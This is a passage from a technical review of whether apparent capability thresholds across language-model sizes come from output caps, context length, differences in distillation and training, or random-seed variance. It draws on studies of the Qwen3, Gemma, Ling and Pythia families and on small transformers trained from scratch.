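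### A cap that held back the largest model

The largest model can also lose the most from a cap on output. In *SOOHAK*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on new mathematics problems written mainly by mathematicians. The Mini set has 702 problems, from school olympiad to early graduate level. The Challenge set has 340 harder problems, many close to research level. A third set, Refusal, has 99 flawed problems, and a model gets credit only for pointing out the flaw. Each model had three tries at a problem and passed if any try was right. The default output cap was 16,384 tokens.

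These are the results for the Qwen3 models that Alibaba tuned for long reasoning. The number after "A" in a model's name gives its active parameter count in billions.

| Model | Output budget (tokens) | Mini (percent) | Challenge (percent) | Refusal (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16,384 | 63.25 | 8.24 | 24.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 | 71.23 | 15.59 | 21.21 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16,384 | 67.66 | 15.00 | 5.05 |
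| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81,920 | 70.23 | 22.35 | 9.09 |

At the default budget, the 235B model scored slightly lower than the 30B model on both Mini and Challenge. The standard Qwen3 models, by contrast, improved steadily with size on Challenge, from 2.9 percent at 0.6B to 15.3 percent at 32B. Son and colleagues conclude that the limit on output lowered the largest model's scores.

The evidence for this is stronger on Challenge than on Mini. On Mini, the 235B model trailed the 30B model by 25 problems and recovered 18 of them with the larger budget. But the original deficit was 3.6 points, and the margin of error on a difference between two such scores is almost 5, so chance could explain it. On Challenge, the larger budget raised the number of solved problems from 51 to 76, which is harder to attribute to chance.

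Son and colleagues reran only the 235B model with the larger budget. Its best Challenge score is almost 7 points higher than the 30B model's, but it had no lead when the budgets were equal. The 30B model might have gained just as much from the extra tokens. Son and colleagues also don't report how many answers hit the limit, which would show directly how much each model lost.

The choice of problems also put the largest model at a disadvantage. Son and colleagues bought 112 of the Challenge problems from another collection. For most of the others, they kept a problem only if several large open models, including Qwen3-235B, had failed to solve it. A model used to filter problems this way will tend to do worse on them than an equally good model that wasn't used.

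With five times the token budget (81,920 tokens), the 235B model spotted the flaw in 9 problems instead of 5, still far fewer than the 30B model's 21. Most of the gap in Refusal scores must have another cause, unless even the larger budget was too small.

### Long problems and hard problems

Harder problems are often longer, so it is difficult to tell whether a small model fails because of the reasoning or the amount of text. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found a way around this difficulty. They wrote problems in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and if-then rules, and asked whether a given statement followed from the facts and rules. The depth of a problem is the number of rules in the longest chain of its proof. They created 200 problems at each even-numbered depth from 0 to 22, half with a provable statement, so guessing scores 50 percent.

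Every rule and fact in a problem was part of the proof, so deeper problems were longer. The median length rose from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much length and depth each affected the log-odds of a correct answer. For the four open models in their later comparison, the coefficient was −1.48 for length and −0.15 for depth, and the depth coefficient was small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, this means the models fail because of the length of the text rather than the depth of the proof.

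But length and depth had a correlation of 0.97, so the data contained hardly any long problems with shallow proofs or short problems with deep ones. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of r between two factors multiplies each estimate's standard error by 1/√(1 − r²), which is about 4 at r = 0.97. The regression could estimate the combined effect of length and depth, but it couldn't reliably separate their individual effects.

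To separate them, Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote 50 new sets of rules and facts and asked about statements at several depths within each set. A shallow question and a deep one now came with exactly the same text. The correlation fell to almost zero, and the coefficients became −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, both too large to be chance. These are the average scores of the four models in the original problems and in the new ones, where the median length was always 2,604 tokens:

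| Depth | Original length (tokens) | Original score (percent) | Score at fixed length (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

At depth 0, where the model only has to find a fact in the text, the longer text lowered the score by almost 14 points. With the length fixed, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered it by another 17. Each coefficient gives the effect of one standard deviation, so the two are comparable only for the spread of lengths and depths in these problems. A test with much longer texts could make length look more important again.

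The study's regression estimated a separate baseline for each of two models from the same family, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B. The 27B model's odds of a correct answer were about 2.2 times the 4B model's on the original problems and about five times on the fixed-length problems, so its advantage doesn't depend on very long inputs. The advantage may have been smaller on the original set because that set included very deep problems, on which neither model did well. Both models sometimes ran out of tokens, however, so some of the advantage could still come from the output budget.

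### What a longer window costs

A longer context window can harm a model's performance, so a larger sibling does not necessarily benefit from having one. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) compared short- and long-window versions of the same model, using Microsoft's Phi-3 at 3.8 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion. They tested the models on ordinary short questions, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The long-window version did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. It did better in a 24th, which they did not test for significance.

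The long-window versions had also received extra training, so the window may not be the only reason. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore trained their own models at four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens from long books. At each size, they varied only the training length, from 512 to about 32,000 tokens. Scores on short tasks rose until the training length reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined at all four sizes. They attribute the decline to a model having less need to store information in its parameters if it can usually find that information earlier in the text.

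They found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions. Some models trained with eight helpful documents attached to each question, and others with eight documents from a different subject. The models trained with helpful documents later scored 2 to 6 points lower than the others when answering without any documents, although the difference for the 8-billion-parameter model could be due to chance.

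Training on long texts doesn't always harm a model's performance on short ones. *PolicyLong* (2026) describes a training method that preserved short-text performance and slightly improved it after fine-tuning. But a longer training length is at least as likely to lower the larger model's score on short problems as to raise it, so it is a poor explanation for a lead on those problems. It could even make a real lead look smaller.

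### How to count unfinished answers

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 open models on chains of up to 128 if-then rules, with 20 problems at each length. They excluded a problem from the score and reported it separately if it exceeded the model's context window or the answer reached the output limit.

Counting missing results as errors can greatly change a model's score. Islam and colleagues ran Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus on two computers, under slightly different names. On a graphics card with 8 GB of memory and a context window of 8,192 tokens, the model produced valid results for only 3 of the 20 longest chains, all of them correct. On a 24 GB card with a window of 32,768 tokens, it got 19 of 20 right. If they had counted the 17 missing results as errors, the scores would have been 15 and 95 percent. They list the first run among the small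 models and the second among the large ones, so the difference would have looked like a large effect of size, even though both runs appear to use the same model.

Leaving out unfinished answers also biases the score, because the answers that remain are probably those that needed the least reasoning. A score of 3 out of 3 is also very weak evidence, with a 95 percent interval of 44 to 100 percent. It is safer to give two scores, one counting every unfinished answer as wrong and the other counting them all as right. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the smaller card, the scores are 15 and 100 percent, so we can learn almost nothing about its reasoning from that run. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which finished 18 of the longest chains and got them all right, the scores are 90 and 100 percent.

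An unfinished answer is sometimes a failure of reasoning. The Qwen3.5 models wrote more as the Prolog problems got deeper, but Al-Negheimish and colleagues think the extra text may not have improved their proofs. If a model keeps writing without making progress, a higher output limit won't help it, and leaving out its unfinished answers would overstate its reasoning ability.

### Testing for an effect of length

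A tester can rule out most cases of overflowing the context window by choosing problems short enough to fit in the smallest model's window along with the whole output budget. The smallest Qwen3 models have a window of 32,768 tokens, so an output budget of 16,384 leaves 16,384 for the problem. It is better to use much shorter problems, since the Prolog models lost accuracy at 2,600 tokens even though their windows were at least a hundred times longer.

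The tester should start with the same output budget for every model in the family and can then double it for all of them until no score rises by more than its margin of error. If the gap between models closes, the cap was causing it. If a gap remains when almost every answer is finished, the cap doesn't explain it. A model that still fails to finish after several doublings is probably stuck.

Some models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which testers need to match too. When Son and colleagues raised it from medium to high for GPT-OSS-120B without changing the token budget, the model's Challenge score rose from 18.5 to 26.5 percent. Raising the budget to 81,920 tokens added another 3 points, so even at high effort the default budget may have been too small.

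To find out whether a gap depends on the length of the text, the tester has to separate length from the reasoning required. One way is to ask shallow and deep questions about the same text, as in the second Prolog experiment. Another is to add irrelevant material while keeping the reasoning the same. Islam and colleagues did this by adding up to 128 irrelevant rules to a chain of four. With all 128, Gemma 4 E2B got 16 of 20 problems right, while its 12B sibling never fell below 19 at any number of added rules. A difference of three or so problems could easily be chance, and added rules give a model more to ignore as well as more to read. With more problems, the same design could show whether the gap changes with length. If it is equally large at every length, something other than the amount of text is causing it. A gap that opens only as the text grows points to a difference in effective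 length, which is a real advantage for the larger model but isn't evidence that it has learned a new kind of reasoning.

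## Can differences in training explain the gap?

Companies often put the most work into their largest models and then use those models to train the smaller ones. Larger and smaller models in the same family may therefore differ in training as well as size.

### How developers train the smaller models

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student learns to imitate text the teacher wrote. It can also learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token that came next.

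Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes eight models, all pre-trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Only the 32B and 235B-A22B models went through all four stages of post-training: fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuning that lets the model answer with or without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. The first round of reinforcement learning raised the 235B model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1 percent.

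The other six models learned from the two large ones in two phases. In the first, called off-policy distillation, they imitated the large models' answers. In the second, called on-policy distillation, they wrote their own answers, and Alibaba adjusted the six models to match a large model's probabilities for each token in those answers.

| Model | Post-training | MATH before post-training (percent) | AIME 2024 without written reasoning (percent) | AIME 2024 with written reasoning (percent) |
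|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Distilled | 32.4 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| 1.7B | Distilled | 43.5 | 13.4 | 48.3 |
| 4B | Distilled | 54.1 | 25.0 | 73.8 |
| 8B | Distilled | 60.8 | 29.1 | 76.0 |
| 14B | Distilled | 62.0 | 31.7 | 79.3 |
| 30B-A3B | Distilled | 59.0 | 32.8 | 80.4 |
| 32B | Full | 61.6 | 31.0 | 81.4 |
| 235B-A22B | Full | 71.8 | 40.1 | 85.7 |

With written reasoning, the score climbs from 10.7 to 73.8 percent between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. All the models in that range are distilled, so the switch to full post-training can't explain the climb. The switch happens between 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the score rises by only 2.1 points. That rise might have been larger if Alibaba had not distilled the 14B model.

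According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained the 27B model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens, but distilled the 9B model over 8 trillion and the 2B model over 2 trillion. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation during pre-training for the next generation, where the amount of text also differed by model: 2 trillion tokens for the 1B, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B.

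Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 by pruning (removing parts of) a larger trained model, then used distillation to restore some of the lost performance. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* points out that these models derive from the 8B Llama, so the three Llama sizes it tests are not independent evidence about scale. The five Qwen2.5 models it tests were each pre-trained separately.

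### Which way each difference bends the curve

Distillation usually raises the student's score, which makes the gap between student and teacher look smaller. In a Google test, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. In another test, a distilled model with 400 million parameters reached the same perplexity as a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, so distillation had about the same effect as making the model 2.5 times larger.

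If the same held at 9 billion parameters, the distilled Gemma 2 9B would perform like a model of about 22 billion trained from scratch, which is close to the size of the 27B model, the largest in the family. Their GSM8K scores were indeed close, at 68.6 percent for the 9B and 74.0 percent for the 27B, while the 2B model scored 24.3 percent. The large rise between 2 and 9 billion parameters may not be due to size alone, because the 9B model also had four times as much training text as the 2B. The levelling off above 9 billion may be largely due to distillation.

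The size of this effect is hard to predict, so subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct for it. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that larger teachers do not always produce better students. In one of its tests, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher gave better results than one with 8 billion.

Alibaba's experiment with Qwen3-8B shows how distillation can hide a size threshold. After off-policy distillation, the model scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. Alibaba then trained it further in two separate ways. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent. With a pass mark of 70 percent, only the version trained with on-policy distillation passes, as the 32B model does. On-policy distillation also took about a tenth of the GPU hours (1,800 against 17,920), so a developer has good reason to choose it for smaller models.

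Distillation can also create an apparent threshold if it is done better at some sizes than at others. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the 1.7B Qwen3 base model scored 14.2 percent on AIME 2024 after supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, while Alibaba's post-trained 4B model scored 74.6 percent. A chart of those two models would show a jump of about 60 points for slightly more than double the size. With Alibaba's own post-trained 1.7B model instead, the jump is about 26 points.

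Training models in a family on different amounts of text changes how steeply scores rise with model size. Suppose that a score depends only on training compute and rises from 10 to 90 percent over an 81-fold increase in compute. If every model trains on the same amount of text, compute is proportional to size, so the rise also takes an 81-fold increase in size. If the amount of text grows in proportion to size, compute grows with the square of size, and the same rise takes only a ninefold increase in size. Gemma 3 follows this second pattern between 4B and 12B, where size triples and compute rises ninefold. From 12B to 27B, the amount of text hardly grows, so a curve of score against size would tend to flatten there.

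The cutoff date of the training data can matter too. If a developer trains the largest model in a family last, its data may include discussions of a test that are missing from the smaller models' data, which would inflate its score on that test. If the smaller models are trained later, as often happens when a company adds cheaper versions to an existing family, their scores may be inflated instead.

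The largest Qwen3 model, 235B-A22B, is hard to compare by size with the 32B model because it uses a mixture of experts. It has about seven times as many total parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, compared with 32 billion for the smaller model. Alibaba reports that its mixture-of-experts models match ordinary models with five times as many active parameters. By that rule, the 235B model is equivalent to an ordinary model with about 110 billion parameters, roughly 3.4 times the size of the 32B model.

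A change in training can raise scores more than doubling a model's size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists AIME 2025 scores for models that answer without a separate reasoning phase. The original Qwen3 models scored 19.1 percent at 4B and 20.9 at 8B, while a later 4B version, labelled 2507, scored 47.4. The Qwen3-VL models, which also handle images, scored 22.2 at 2B, 46.6 at 4B and 45.9 at 8B. With a pass mark of 40 percent, the Qwen3-VL family has a threshold between 2B and 4B, while the original Qwen3 models fall short at both 4B and 8B.

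Researchers disagree about whether a model family with distilled members is suitable for studying the effects of size. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) left Qwen3 out of a size comparison because Alibaba had distilled the smaller models. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) calls the same models an ideal testbed because they all learned from a common source. Its classifier, trained to distinguish the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B from that of smaller Qwen3 models, was right 80 to 93 percent of the time for the 0.6B model and less often for models closer in size to the 32B.

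The distilled models all went through the same training procedure, so differences among them are reasonable evidence about the effect of size. A difference between a distilled model and the 32B model is weaker evidence, because the 32B model learned to reason through a different procedure.

### The same reasoning training at several sizes

A cleaner test is to give every model in the family the same reasoning training. Some researchers who have done this report that the training works only above a certain size, which would make it an emergent technique in the 2022 sense.

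*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025) describes experiments that fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on just 29 traces, or pieces of written reasoning, from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model. The 32B model recovered much of the reasoning performance that normally comes from expensive reinforcement learning. The 1.5B and 7B models gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out traces improved.

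To test whether the gap arose because the 32B model had more parameters to adjust, the researchers repeated the training with a rank-1 LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains only a very small correction to it. This left roughly 10 million trainable parameters, 0.03 percent of the original number and far fewer than even the 1.5B model has. The 32B model still improved substantially. The paper concludes that large models may already have the latent ability from their earlier training, so a few examples are enough to bring it out.

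That is plausible, since 29 examples can hardly teach much mathematics. But the study included no model between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the benefit appears suddenly or builds gradually across that range. It also doesn't show how the smaller models would have done with more examples.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, used far more data. They trained the 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen3 base models (the versions without post-training) on 20,480 maths problems with correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. Each model went through the set eight times. The 14B model improved on a broad range of tests, the 8B and 4B models improved less, and the 1.7B model improved only slightly or got worse on every test.

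On AIME 2024, the 8B and 14B models scored 12.0 and 14.7 percent before reasoning training, and 47.7 and 66.0 percent after it. The gap grew from less than 3 points to about 18, although both models were trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Reasoning training can therefore greatly widen a small difference between models in the same family. However, the gains were smaller at each step down in size from 14B to 1.7B, so the benefit of training seems to increase gradually with model size rather than begin at a single threshold.

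Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, ran a more controlled experiment with five Qwen2.5 base models of different sizes. One teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered every prompt twice, once with written reasoning and once without. For each size, the researchers trained one student on the answers with reasoning and another on the plain answers. They did this with a general set of 1.3 million prompts and with a mathematical set of 300,000. The table gives the reasoning-trained student's score minus the other student's, in percentage points.

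| Training prompts | Test | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Maths, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| General | General knowledge, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| Maths | Maths, open-ended | −5.3 | +3.2 | +12.0 | +14.0 | +14.9 |
| Maths | General knowledge, multiple choice | −14.9 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| Maths | General tasks, open-ended | −23.6 | −12.5 | −11.2 | −6.1 | −1.6 |

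Larger students generally gain more, but the size at which reasoning starts to help depends on the data and the test. That size is below 0.5 billion parameters in the first row, between 3 and 7 billion in the fourth, and above 14 billion in the last. The gain mostly rises gradually with size, and the point where it passes zero is just one cut-off along that rise.

Boizard and colleagues do describe 7 billion parameters as a capacity threshold, but in a different sense. Reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, so a developer could use the same compute to train a larger model on plain answers. Reasoning matched or beat that larger model only at 7 billion parameters and above, and only on open-ended tasks. Below that size, reasoning often improved the score but took more compute than using a bigger model.

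### Reinforcement learning at a trillion parameters

These studies all use supervised training, in which the model copies solutions. Reinforcement learning may depend more on size, because a model has to find a correct solution before training can reward it. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two mixture-of-experts models from the Ling-2.5 family, one with 104 billion parameters (7.4 billion active) and the other with a trillion (63 billion active). Both began reinforcement learning straight from the base model, with no worked solutions from people or other models.

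The larger model learned faster and reached a higher level. It scored 83.3 percent on AIME 2025 after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller one scored 63.5 percent after 5,200. Tang and colleagues conclude that a model needs massive capacity for this kind of training to be effective. That overstates their result, since the smaller model also improved steadily throughout.

They then fine-tuned the smaller model on the larger one's solutions and retrained the larger base model on a trimmed selection of its own correct solutions.

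| Test | 104B, own reinforcement learning (percent) | 104B, trained on the 1T model's solutions (percent) | 1T, own reinforcement learning (percent) | 1T, retrained on its own solutions (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 65.3 | 78.0 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 50.3 | 62.6 | 66.2 | 71.2 |

The gap between the two models was 16 to 20 points when each relied on its own reinforcement learning, but 6 to 10 points when both trained on the larger model's solutions. On most of these tests, about half or more of the original gap therefore came from methods the smaller model could learn but had not discovered. The size threshold for discovering a method of reasoning may be much higher than the threshold for using it.

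Tang and colleagues also report that the 104B model needed a specially designed reward before it laid out its work in steps and checked its answers, whereas the trillion-parameter model began to do both without one. The experiment compared only two sizes, almost ten times apart, so it can't show how sharply these behaviours appear as size increases.

### Lack of capacity or unsuitable traces

A small model that fails to benefit from reasoning traces may lack the capacity to learn from them. It may instead have been trained on too few traces, or on traces that suit it poorly.

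Qwen3-1.7B is good evidence that the gap isn't simply due to a lack of capacity. Ren and colleagues had almost no success with it, and *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports 12.9 percent on AIME 2024 after supervised training. Alibaba's version has the same number of parameters and scores 48.3 percent. Formatting doesn't explain the difference. When reinforcement learning raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 61 to 85 percent, the score rose only from 12.9 to 14.2 percent.

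Alibaba doesn't say how much data it used for distillation, so quantity may explain part of its success. The on-policy phase probably also helped. A student trained only to imitate a teacher's solutions isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. In the on-policy phase, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on text the student generated, including its mistakes. This phase raised Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score by 19 points over off-policy distillation alone.

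Too little training can make a model worse. Ren and colleagues found that scores on several tests fell early in training, then recovered and passed their starting level. *Through the Valley*, an earlier paper they cite, found the same pattern as the amount of data grew. A small set of traces made answers longer and less accurate, and more data reversed the damage, especially in larger models. The 7B model with 29 traces may have been at the bottom of such a dip. In the experiment by Boizard and colleagues, a 7B model from the same family gained 21 points on open-ended maths after training on 1.3 million examples.

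The studies also started from different kinds of model. Boizard and colleagues used base models, but the 29-trace study used Instruct models, which Alibaba had already trained to solve problems. A small Instruct model therefore has more existing ability that further training could damage. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports that distilling a 32B reasoning model into the 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5-Instruct models lowered their scores on MATH and AIME 2024, even though their reasoning became much longer and more sophisticated.

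Parameter count is a poor measure of what a model can learn. Ren and colleagues trained InternLM2.5-20B, an older base model from another family, on the same maths traces. Its AIME 2024 score rose only from 1.7 to 16.7 percent, a far smaller gain than that of Qwen3-8B, which is less than half its size. What a model learned in pre-training seems to determine how much it gains from traces, and within a family that knowledge usually grows with size.

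Capacity still matters. Alibaba's 0.6B model reached only 10.7 percent on AIME 2024, although it was distilled in the same way as the others. Small students in the other studies also kept writing long answers that made little progress. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones and that small models often explored dead ends or restated the problem. The failures reported so far between about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters come mostly from particular training methods. At around half a billion, a real capacity limit is more likely, though a better method might shift it too.

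### Thresholds that move with the recipe

If training has this much influence, a threshold found by pooling models from different families is hard to interpret. In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) tested 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from GPT-2, SmolLM2, OpenELM, TinyLlama, Stable LM 2 and Gemma 2. On 1,221 commonsense questions, models above 1.6 billion parameters did much better than those below 1.5 billion, and Hsiao and Dutta call 1.6 billion a critical threshold for reasoning.

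The largest model below that line is GPT-2 XL, from 2019, with 1.54 billion parameters. Stable LM 2, from 2024, is just above it with 1.64 billion. Five years of progress in data and training is a much more likely cause of the gap than a 7 percent increase in size. Hsiao and Dutta acknowledge that OpenELM, whose largest model has 3 billion parameters, does not fit the pattern.

Hsiao and Dutta also tested six rules of logical deduction, and the location of the gap depended on the rule. For proof by cases, it fell between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters, while for proof by contradiction it was again between 1.5 and 1.6 billion. The GPT-2 models got only three worked examples per question on this test instead of eight, because their context window was too short. Hsiao and Dutta then fine-tuned six models of at most 355 million parameters on 1,800 examples. These models, all less than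 a quarter of the supposed critical size, became much better at four of the six rules.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, looked for thresholds within families instead, using 63 base models from 16 families. The study concerns the relation between two scores. One is for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, which Amin treats as a measure of reasoning. The other is for TruthfulQA. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, Amin calculates

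coupling = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score

HellaSwag scores normally rise with size, so a negative coupling means the larger model in a family reasons better but is less truthful. Amin reports that the coupling is negative among small models in most families and becomes positive above some critical size.

| Family | Models | Critical size (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
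| OPT | 8 | 0.12 |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 |
| Falcon | 3 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 4 | none found |
| Qwen3 | 5 | none found |

The critical size varies almost 60-fold between families, and in Phi and Qwen3 the two scores rise together at every size tested. Amin attributes this mainly to carefully selected training data, but concedes that other parts of the recipe also changed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training can't explain it, since these are base models. But Qwen3's pre-training text included trillions of tokens that earlier Qwen models had extracted or generated, so its smallest models had learned partly from larger ones before any formal distillation.

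The individual values are much less certain than they appear in the table, because differences between neighbouring sizes are very noisy. TruthfulQA has 817 questions. At a score of 31 percent, each model's standard error is about 1.6 points, and the standard error of the difference between two models is up to 2.3 points, though it is smaller if they tend to miss the same questions. If the larger model is really 1 point more truthful and the standard error of the difference is 2 points, the measured change will have the wrong sign about 31 percent of the time. Dividing by a small change in HellaSwag score magnifies the error further.

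Amin describes Pythia as the best-characterised family, but the 95 percent interval for its critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, a 4.6-fold range. The largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, so the data are consistent with no reversal within the family at all. Amin also reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across all eight Pythia models. Two of them are above the supposed critical size, but with such a strong negative correlation, truthfulness could have recovered only slightly.

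Amin presents the Allen Institute's first OLMo family as independent confirmation. From 1 to 7 billion parameters, its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points while its TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1 percent, so the coupling was zero, as expected at the boundary. But Amin had used OLMo's scores to calibrate that boundary. A 2-point error in the TruthfulQA difference would also have moved the coupling to about 0.14 or −0.14, so chance could have put OLMo on either side of the boundary.

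## Would the threshold stay in the same place if the models were trained again?

Training a language model involves chance. The developer starts from random parameter values and shuffles the training text. A number called the random seed determines both, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different model. Most families have only one model at each size, because a second run costs as much as the first. Even in a comparison with no confounds, a gap between two sizes might not appear again if the models were retrained. Testing the same models on more questions wouldn't show whether it would.

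### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with 250 seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition, for roughly 3,000 runs per task. In the counting task, the model is given two numbers and lists every whole number from one to the other. In the addition task, it adds two numbers and writes the answer from the last digit to the first, with markers that show which digits line up. The training examples had counting sequences of up to length 30 and sums of up to 35 digits. The tests used counting sequences of length 60 and sums of 40 digits, so a model could do well only if it had learned a method that works on lengths longer than those in training.

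The researchers varied size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads in each layer. Attention heads are the components that let the network draw on earlier tokens. For addition, one series of models had 1 to 12 layers with 8 heads per layer, and the other had 6 layers with 1 to 12 heads per layer.

At the smallest sizes, no model could do the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high accuracy. A scaling curve is therefore smooth where runs at neighbouring sizes come from the same cluster, and jumps where they come from different clusters.

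On the counting task, seed 205 gave the most linear of the 250 curves and seed 93 the one with the highest breakthroughness, although the data and settings were the same. A researcher who saw only seed 93 would report an emergent ability rather than the steady improvement seen with seed 205. Most seeds fall between these extremes. Using the same seed at every size doesn't remove chance, because a seed's starting values at one size have no meaningful relation to its starting values at another. Each curve is in effect one random draw per size, as in an ordinary comparison of models from one family.

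### The most common score and the average

As the addition models grew, the most common score rose abruptly at one size, while the mean over all seeds rose more gradually. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it reached 20 percent accuracy. The share of successful runs and the mean score among those runs also rose gradually, apart from a larger change between 2 and 3 layers.

Suppose, for example, that a model family has four sizes, a successful training run scores 90 percent, a failed run scores zero, and the chance of success rises with size.

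| Size | Runs that succeed (percent) | Mean score (percent) | Most common score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Third | 70 | 63 | 90 |
| Largest | 90 | 81 | 90 |

A researcher who trains one model at each size will see one of these patterns:

| Result of the four runs | Probability (percent) |
|---|---|
| Only the largest model succeeds | 17.0 |
| Only the two largest succeed | 39.7 |
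| All but the smallest succeed | 17.0 |
| All four succeed or all four fail | 3.8 |
| A smaller model succeeds where a larger one fails | 22.5 |

The probability that only the two largest succeed, for example, is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9. Altogether, the researcher has a 74 percent chance of seeing one clean step from failure to success. If two teams each train the whole family and both see a clean step, they will place it between the same two sizes only about 40 percent of the time.

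More runs make the position of the step more reliable. If each size is judged by the majority of its runs, the step falls between the second and third sizes about 69 percent of the time with five runs per size, and about 90 percent of the time with 15. A developer can't afford 15 runs of a large model, but a researcher working with small models can concentrate the extra runs on the sizes on either side of an apparent jump.

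### The smallest size that can succeed

Zhao and colleagues also compared the full spread of addition scores at each size with the spread at the largest size. The difference shrank sharply at 3 layers in one series and 2 heads per layer in the other, the sizes at which highly successful runs first appeared. They call these sizes the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

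Researchers who train each size only once will therefore tend to overestimate the minimum size needed to learn the task. In the invented family, even the smallest model can learn it, but nine out of ten researchers who train that model once will conclude that it can't.

The minimum capacity may itself be a sharp threshold, because the successful cluster appeared suddenly instead of splitting off gradually from the failing one. But the sizes increase in large steps, because layers can only be added whole and going from one head to two roughly quadruples the parameters in each layer. The exact position is also uncertain. The paper's appendix lists 2 layers among the addition settings with the clearest pairs of clusters, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of 3. Even 200 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5 percent.

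Parameter count alone doesn't determine the minimum. On the counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on, but they failed the longer test at every width. A wide one-layer model can have more parameters than a narrow four-layer one.

On the counting task, mean accuracy in four-layer models also fell and then rose as the layers became wider. It dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded at intermediate widths, where success on this task meant scoring above 50 percent. The mean score of the successful runs kept rising with width. A researcher who did only one run at each size might have concluded that wider models were worse at counting, when they were only less likely to learn the general method.

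### Why larger models may succeed more often

One possible reason, suggested in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), is that wider networks are more likely to contain neurons with lucky starting weights. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network of 100 neurons to work out whether an odd number of five particular bits were switched on in a string of 50. They then kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their starting values and trained them again. This small network learned quickly, while most randomly initialised networks of the same size did not.

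In a simplified version, suppose that each of m units has an independent probability q of a lucky start, and that one lucky unit is enough. The chance that the network succeeds is then

1 − (1 − q)^m

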